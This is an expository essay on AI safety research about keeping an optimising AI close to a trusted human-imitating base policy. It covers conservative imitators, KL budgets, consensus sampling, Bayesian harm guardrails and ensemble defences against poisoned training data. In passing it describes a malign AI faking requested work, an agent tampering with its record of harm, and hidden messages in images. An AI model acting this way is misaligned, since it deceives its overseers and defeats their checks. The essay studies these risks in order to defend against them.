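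How a program responds to a request for a higher return than any in its data depends on its design. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared two designs on a simulated walking robot. When most of the recordings were poor, a simple network did well up to roughly the best recorded return, then got much worse as the request rose further. A Decision Transformer stayed at about its best level. They suspected that the transformer was not using the request, which it receives as a separate input. When they merged the request with the description of the situation, so that the transformer could not process one without the other, its performance also dropped quickly.

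Both designs had the same data and the same request, so the difference came from the designs alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that the training objective does not constrain behaviour for returns far above those in the data. Nguyen and colleagues made the simple network more reliable by training it to stay close to the best recorded attempts when the request is too high. This is sensible, but the network then does not deliver what the user asked for.

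*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the limit in one respect. Suppose the representative once got a meeting with a huge client but lost the deal, and in another year closed a difficult deal brilliantly. No recording shows both successes, but a program could combine them. The paper's method does this by requesting, at each step, the best return that any recording achieved from the current situation. The paper proves that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best policy the standard method can produce.

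Even so, it uses only actions that the demonstrator took in similar situations. According to *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025), a program needs a separate estimate of the value of actions to choose better ones that are missing from the data. An outcome that requires a new combination of familiar actions may therefore be missing from the records only because it is rare, whereas the forged signature is missing because the representative would never forge one.

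### Asking for work that no human would produce

When a language model is conditioned on a surprising success, one possible explanation is that someone or something other than the demonstrator wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues treat such a model as a predictor of the text that the world would produce, with the prompt as an observation from which the model infers a probable cause. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a model asked for research far beyond what people would soon produce may predict what an AI would write, and that AI might be malign.

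They illustrate this with an article about the future of AI that GPT-3.5 had written. When they prompted the model to name the article's author, it answered "an AI writer", though they note that its later training may have biased it towards this answer. They expected the problem to grow as AI systems improved and wrote more of the internet.

The danger depends on the probability the model assigns to a malign superintelligence already existing. Such a system could arrange for almost any observation, so conditioning does little to rule it out. Suppose that probability is one in a million, and that such a system would always fake the requested work. If the probability that people would produce the work is also one in a million, the model should assign the two explanations equal probability. If it is one in a billion, the model should assign 99.9% probability to the malign system. That falls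 to 50% if only one in 1,000 such systems would fake the work. The forged signature example uses the same calculation, but compares models of one person instead of possible authors.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to make a human author more likely, and each has a drawback:

- The operators could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This makes future AI less likely, but not an AI that already exists and is faking the news.
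- Training only on old text moves the question to a time when advanced AI was less likely, but sacrifices much of the useful data.
- Removing all AI-written text from the data might teach the model never to predict an AI author. But the filter would have to be nearly perfect, and a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wants.
- Splitting the research into many short tasks makes each request more plausible. But feeding the results into the next request makes that request less plausible, because a year of research has apparently appeared overnight. And if each run had an independent 0.1% chance of a malign author, the operators could expect to meet one in about 1,000 runs.

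Hubinger and colleagues' last suggestion is that operators try increasingly unlikely requests and stop as soon as the results no longer improve, since going further adds risk and no benefit. They believe that careful conditioning might safely reach what some conceivable group of humans could do, but nothing fully beyond that.

One reply is that the predictor cannot write a superintelligence's plan if it does not know how to devise such a plan. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about stories in which an AI takes over the world. Hubinger and colleagues answer that a person with only human abilities who did their best to act as a malign superintelligence would still be a bad adviser. This seems right for advice that people would trust, but the limit to human abilities makes a sudden takeover less likely than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

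Another reply is that an imitator can outperform its demonstrators without predicting a different author. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess game records, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They sampled at low temperature, which makes the likeliest moves even likelier. Suppose each player finds the best move 60% of the time and spreads their errors over many other moves. A player would make 40 perfect moves in a row about once in 750 million attempts, while a model that always chose the likeliest move would do so every time. The model's divergence from the players would be 20.4 nats, which exceeds the silent teacher's budget even though the model is only playing good chess.

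So a large divergence is not always a sign of harm, and an outcome that nobody has reached may still be what people do with their scattered errors removed. Removing those errors also removes rare actions that matter, such as the representative's occasional warnings about a security flaw. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two more ways for an imitator to surpass its sources, by choosing the right expert for each question and by combining what different experts know. It leaves out the discovery of skills that none of the sources had, which a request for unprecedented research might require.

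## Optimising within the conservative imitator's limits

Limiting how far an optimiser can stray from a Bayesian imitator fails because the imitator gives some probability to things the demonstrator would never do, and the optimiser can search for them. The conservative imitator errs by giving actions too little probability instead, so Cohen and colleagues propose using it as the base policy. They describe the usual penalty as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" and their replacement as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The replacement excludes an action if any model in the top set predicts that the demonstrator never takes it.

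### Why the limit carries over to the demonstrator

Lowering a base policy's probabilities raises any other policy's KL divergence from it. While the true model is in the top set, the conservative imitator never gives an action or sequence of actions a higher probability than the representative does. So a policy's divergence from the conservative imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the representative.

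It follows directly that every policy within b nats of the conservative imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator, as long as the true model stays in the top set (Theorem 4 of the 2025 paper). The paper calculates the divergence for the client replies that make it largest, so the limit holds however clients behave.

The true model drops out of the top set with probability at most α/w, but the proof assumes that the demonstrator made every choice that changes the weights. The definitions in the 2025 paper calculate the weights from the whole history, which would include the optimiser's own actions. Suppose the optimiser takes three actions that each have a probability of 1% under the true model and 50% under a rival. If the two models started with equal weight, the rival would now have 125,000 times the weight of the true model, enough to remove the true model from the top set at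 α = 10⁻⁵. Designers therefore need to keep the 2022 paper's rule and update the weights only on the demonstrator's own choices.

### Why the optimiser must be free to stop

The conservative imitator's probabilities add up to 1 − θ, where θ is the query probability. In the earlier choice between three emails, it gave 10% to proposing a call and zero to the other two. An optimiser that had to send an email would have to propose a call every time, giving a KL divergence from the imitator of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. An optimiser that always acts has a divergence of at least ln(1/(1 − θ)) nats per decision. A total limit of 10 nats would allow four decisions like this one but not a fifth. If every action has zero probability under at least one model in the top set, θ is 1 and no finite limit would allow the optimiser to act.

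Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimiser decline to act. The designers can give an interrupted run a score of zero, which encourages the optimiser to act whenever its budget allows. Ideally, it would query a human instead of stopping. Theorem 4 covers only the actions that the optimiser picks itself, so the answers to its queries can raise an event's probability above the theorem's limit, as they did for the conservative imitator, but they cannot bring about an event that the demonstrator never causes.

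### What a budget still allows

Being within 10 nats of the representative is a weak restriction. The table shows the highest probability that an event can reach under a policy that always acts, depending on how likely the event is under the demonstrator:

| Budget | Demonstrator: 1 in 10,000 | Demonstrator: 10⁻⁹ | Demonstrator: 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | Demonstrator: never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 16% | 5.9% | 0.4% | 0 |
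| 10 nats | 100% | 52% | 4.4% | 0 |
| 20 nats | 100% | 97% | 8.8% | 0 |

A policy that may stop early can go slightly higher. If every model in the top set agrees with the representative, an optimiser with 10 nats can actually leak the client list 52% of the time, although the demonstrator would do so once in a billion times. Only the figures in the last column give firm protection, and only while the true model is in the top set.

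The conservative base policy may protect better than the theorem guarantees. If just one model in the top set gives the leak zero probability, the optimiser cannot leak the list under any finite budget. But the same rule could block useful actions, such as the security warnings.

The optimiser can still outperform the representative. Suppose she wins a million-dollar contract once in 1,000 tries, and only her choices decide the outcome. If the models in the top set match her behaviour, a policy can win every time while diverging from the imitator by 6.9 nats.

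Doing slightly better at everything requires more divergence. Moving from even odds to 60–40 in favour of the better of two emails adds 0.02 nats. Over 1,000 emails, this adds up to 20 nats, which is also enough for a 97% chance of the leak. Because a limit on total divergence doesn't distinguish between a thousand small improvements and one disaster, the designers cannot allow much more of one without allowing more of the other, as with the earlier cap on success.

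Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They say that their approach leads to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and that they have no plan for achieving the best possible performance. Since nobody can compute the conservative imitator efficiently, they consider replacing the top set with a group of separately trained models. They are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities.

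### Copyright and the lower of two probabilities

Researchers had already used the lowest of several models' probabilities to stop generative models from copying protected works. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to a given work. The model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, it diverges from the safe model by at most k bits. In the strict version, which limits the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities, any event is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as under the safe model. A version that uses KL divergence gives a similar bound only if the logarithm of the ratio is rarely far from its average.

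Their basic algorithm splits the training data into two halves, with each protected work in only one of them, and trains a model on each half. For every output, it takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up to add to 1. If the total variation distance between the two models is d, the lower probabilities add up to 1 − d, so scaling multiplies them by 1/(1 − d). No event can therefore become more than 1/(1 − d) times as likely as it is under either model. In the choice between three emails, d is 0.9 and the factor is 10.

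This approach needs one of the two models to have been trained without each work, but it does not need a true model on a list. The developers can meet this requirement when they split the data, as long as copies of a work don't end up in both halves. If a work may appear in up to m items, they need m + 1 parts. Protecting against a malign planner this way would be harder, because nobody knows which data would keep a model from becoming one.

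In one experiment, Vyas and colleagues added copies of two pictures to a standard set of small images until the two made up about 2% of the data. A model trained on all the data reproduced both pictures. The researchers then rejected any image to which this model assigned more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times the probability assigned by at least one of the models trained on half the data. This removed 3.5% of the full model's output, and none of 2,000 remaining samples copied either picture.

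The resulting bound allows an image to be 2⁵⁰¹ times as likely as under the safe model. Such a factor would be useless for the client list, where one in a billion is about 2⁻³⁰. But Vyas and colleagues estimate that the safe model would produce a particular image by accident with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the chance is negligible even when multiplied by 2⁵⁰¹. For text, they applied the minimum to each token of two language models with 350 million parameters. The average bound per token was 7% of the average entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. If both averages held throughout a passage, the factor would grow with length, but the chance of producing the passage by accident would shrink much faster.

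*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. It notes that the definition's protection covers only one prompt, which must be independent of the training data.

Newer copyright methods resemble optimisation near a trusted base policy. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) sets a budget for how far a stronger, riskier model's output can diverge in total from that of a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text. According to *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026), this method leaks protected text only where the budget is too large for the guarantee to be meaningful. The paper instead certifies selection among the safe model's own drafts. The resulting bound does not depend on the length of the text, for the same reason that best-of-n selection makes no response more than n times as likely. However, selection can only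 return text that the safe model might have written.

### Agreement on whole answers

A safe model is not always easy to identify. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a complete answer from it.
2. Look up the probability that each model gives to this answer.
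3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values, divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer is rejected, try again, and abstain after R failed attempts.

The division in step 3 cancels the chance of having drawn the answer, so in each round the algorithm returns any given answer with probability exactly equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it. That average cannot exceed the average over the s safe models, whichever they are. Adding up the rounds shows that the algorithm's probability of returning an answer from any given set is at most R times the average probability of that set under the s models least likely to produce it.

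With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm gives each answer its lowest probability, as the conservative imitator does, but abstains instead of querying. In the choice between three emails, it would propose a call 10% of the time and otherwise send nothing. With R = 10, it would propose a call 65% of the time and otherwise abstain.

This is the kind of constant factor that Cohen and colleagues could not prove for long histories. If two safe models would each leak the client list with probability 10⁻⁹ and R = 10, the algorithm leaks it with probability at most 10⁻⁸, even if a third model always leaks it. But the factor applies to one complete answer, so if the algorithm chose each of t emails separately, the factors could multiply to as much as Rᵗ. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that risk can accumulate with repeated use.

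Treating a long series of emails as one answer avoids the multiplication but makes the algorithm abstain often. Suppose two safe models are identical except that one signs off with "Regards" in 50% of emails and the other in 60%, independently each time. The overlap between the models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. For a batch of 1,000 emails, it is at most 0.6%. If a third model never produces any of these batches and s is 2, the algorithm needs more than 200 rounds to answer even half the time. The conservative imitator, choosing one email at a time, would query the representative for about 10% of the emails.

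Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on hidden messages in images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources used an image model normally, while the third used it to invisibly encode a fictitious credit card number in the image. Picking a source at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four.

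The test was easy because the two normal sources were identical, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave probability 1 to its own image, which made that image easy to reject. In theory, the abstention rate for this set-up halves with each extra round, from 50% to about 6%, and the results are consistent with this. With only 30 prompts, the zero for hidden numbers is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that records acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and identifies models that are unsafe for particular tasks.

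### Taking the worst forecast of harm

An agent could also go beyond its demonstrators if the designers checked its actions for harm instead of for resemblance to what people do. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the conservative imitator's top set, but fill it with theories of how the world works. A guardrail blocks a proposed action if its probability of harm exceeds a chosen limit under at least one theory in the set.

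As with the demonstrator models, the chance that the true theory ever leaves the set is at most α divided by its prior weight. While the true theory is in the set, the set's highest forecast is at least as high as the true theory's. With independent observations, a simpler rule that uses only the theory with the largest product of current weight and predicted harm also works eventually, but the theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

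This approach doesn't need a demonstrator, and it allows unprecedented actions if every leading theory predicts that they are safe. But it assumes that the list includes a true theory of the world, which is a stronger assumption than that it includes a true model of one person. It also needs a specification of harm. Someone has to provide information from which the program can learn that leaking the client list is harmful, whereas the conservative imitator avoids the leak because the representative does.

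Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Its payments depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so the program considered 1,024 equally likely combinations. To put reward in conflict with safety, they made the machine explode whenever a payment exceeded a certain level. An explosion ended the episode, which otherwise lasted up to 25 pulls.

The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was near zero, so there were few explosions and little reward, but it blocked little when α was near 1, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the theories' forecasts, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. The theorem gives a meaningful guarantee here only when α is below 1/1,024, and a 99% guarantee requires an α a hundred times smaller. The guardrail's forecasts were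 too high more often than the theorem required, but at large α they were usually too low for levers with a 50% chance of explosion. Even a correct limit applies to only one action at a time, and twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. One theory could predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. Data cannot distinguish them until the recording first fails, so with a small enough α, both probably stay in the top set. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, much as the pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events.

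Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to find the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent may also learn to exploit the network's errors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies a related guardrail to predictions, withholding any whose release would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with staying silent. The paper notes that this threshold needs separate analysis where silence is itself risky.

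### Ensembles of language models

The practical method most similar to the conservative imitator comes from work on training data that teach unwanted behaviour. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) collect several datasets for the same task and train a separate copy of a language model, called a teacher, on each. They then use the teachers to generate new answers to all the prompts. At each step, they take the lowest probability that any teacher gives each possible next token, and scale these probabilities up to add to 1. Finally, they train a fresh copy, the student, on these answers, so that only the student has to run afterwards.

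They also prove that a KL penalty towards several models cannot replace the minimum, because it averages the models. Suppose one model leaks the client list with probability 10% and another with probability 10⁻⁹. The policy that minimises the total KL divergence between itself and each model leaks the list about once in 100,000 times if the policy is the first argument of the divergence, and 5% of the time if it is the second. Under the scaled minimum, the probability of a leak stays close to 10⁻⁹.

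In the first test, both datasets taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught a different odd opening word. The student ended 301 of 320 answers with a joke and never used either opening. In another test, the datasets conveyed an unwanted preference for pandas or eagles through number sequences that never mentioned the animals. Here Narang and colleagues used a second rule, which changes a token's probability from the original model's only if all the teachers moved it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes. The student kept 86% of the jokes and named the animals only about half a percentage point more often than the original model. Consensus sampling on whole answers abstained on every request in the first test.

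Requiring unanimity has the same drawback as before. When only three of the four datasets taught the joke, the minimum rule removed it completely. Using the third-highest of the four probabilities brought it back in 104 of 128 answers. But this looser rule also lets through harmful behaviour that enough teachers share. In a test on medical questions, 1 of 80 answers was bad when one of the four teachers had been trained on bad advice, 13 were bad when two had, and 36 when three had.

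These results are encouraging, but they do not give the guarantee of Theorem 4. Scaling up the minimum of the teachers' probabilities can push a probability above what any teacher gives. The student then learns by ordinary training, which does little to limit rare additions. Finding no odd openings in 320 answers is compatible with a rate of about 1%, far above one in a billion. Language models also give almost every token some probability, so the minimum over several models is rarely exactly zero, and so the firm protection for events that never happen does not apply.

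An ensemble has one advantage over the theory, because it can block a harm without containing an exact model of the demonstrator if just one member gives the harm a very low probability. This protection fails if all the members make the same mistake. In the medical test, the teachers trained on bad advice shared their data and differed only in their random seeds. Narang and colleagues also warn that one attacker could pose as several independent sources.

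These experiments also don't include an optimiser that searches for whatever the ensemble still permits. Narang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does use an ensemble in optimisation, in a method that trains language models on people's preferences between answers. It scores each answer by the lowest of the rewards implied by several trained models. This guards against errors in the reward, whereas the conservative base policy is meant to keep an optimiser safe even when its reward is wrong.
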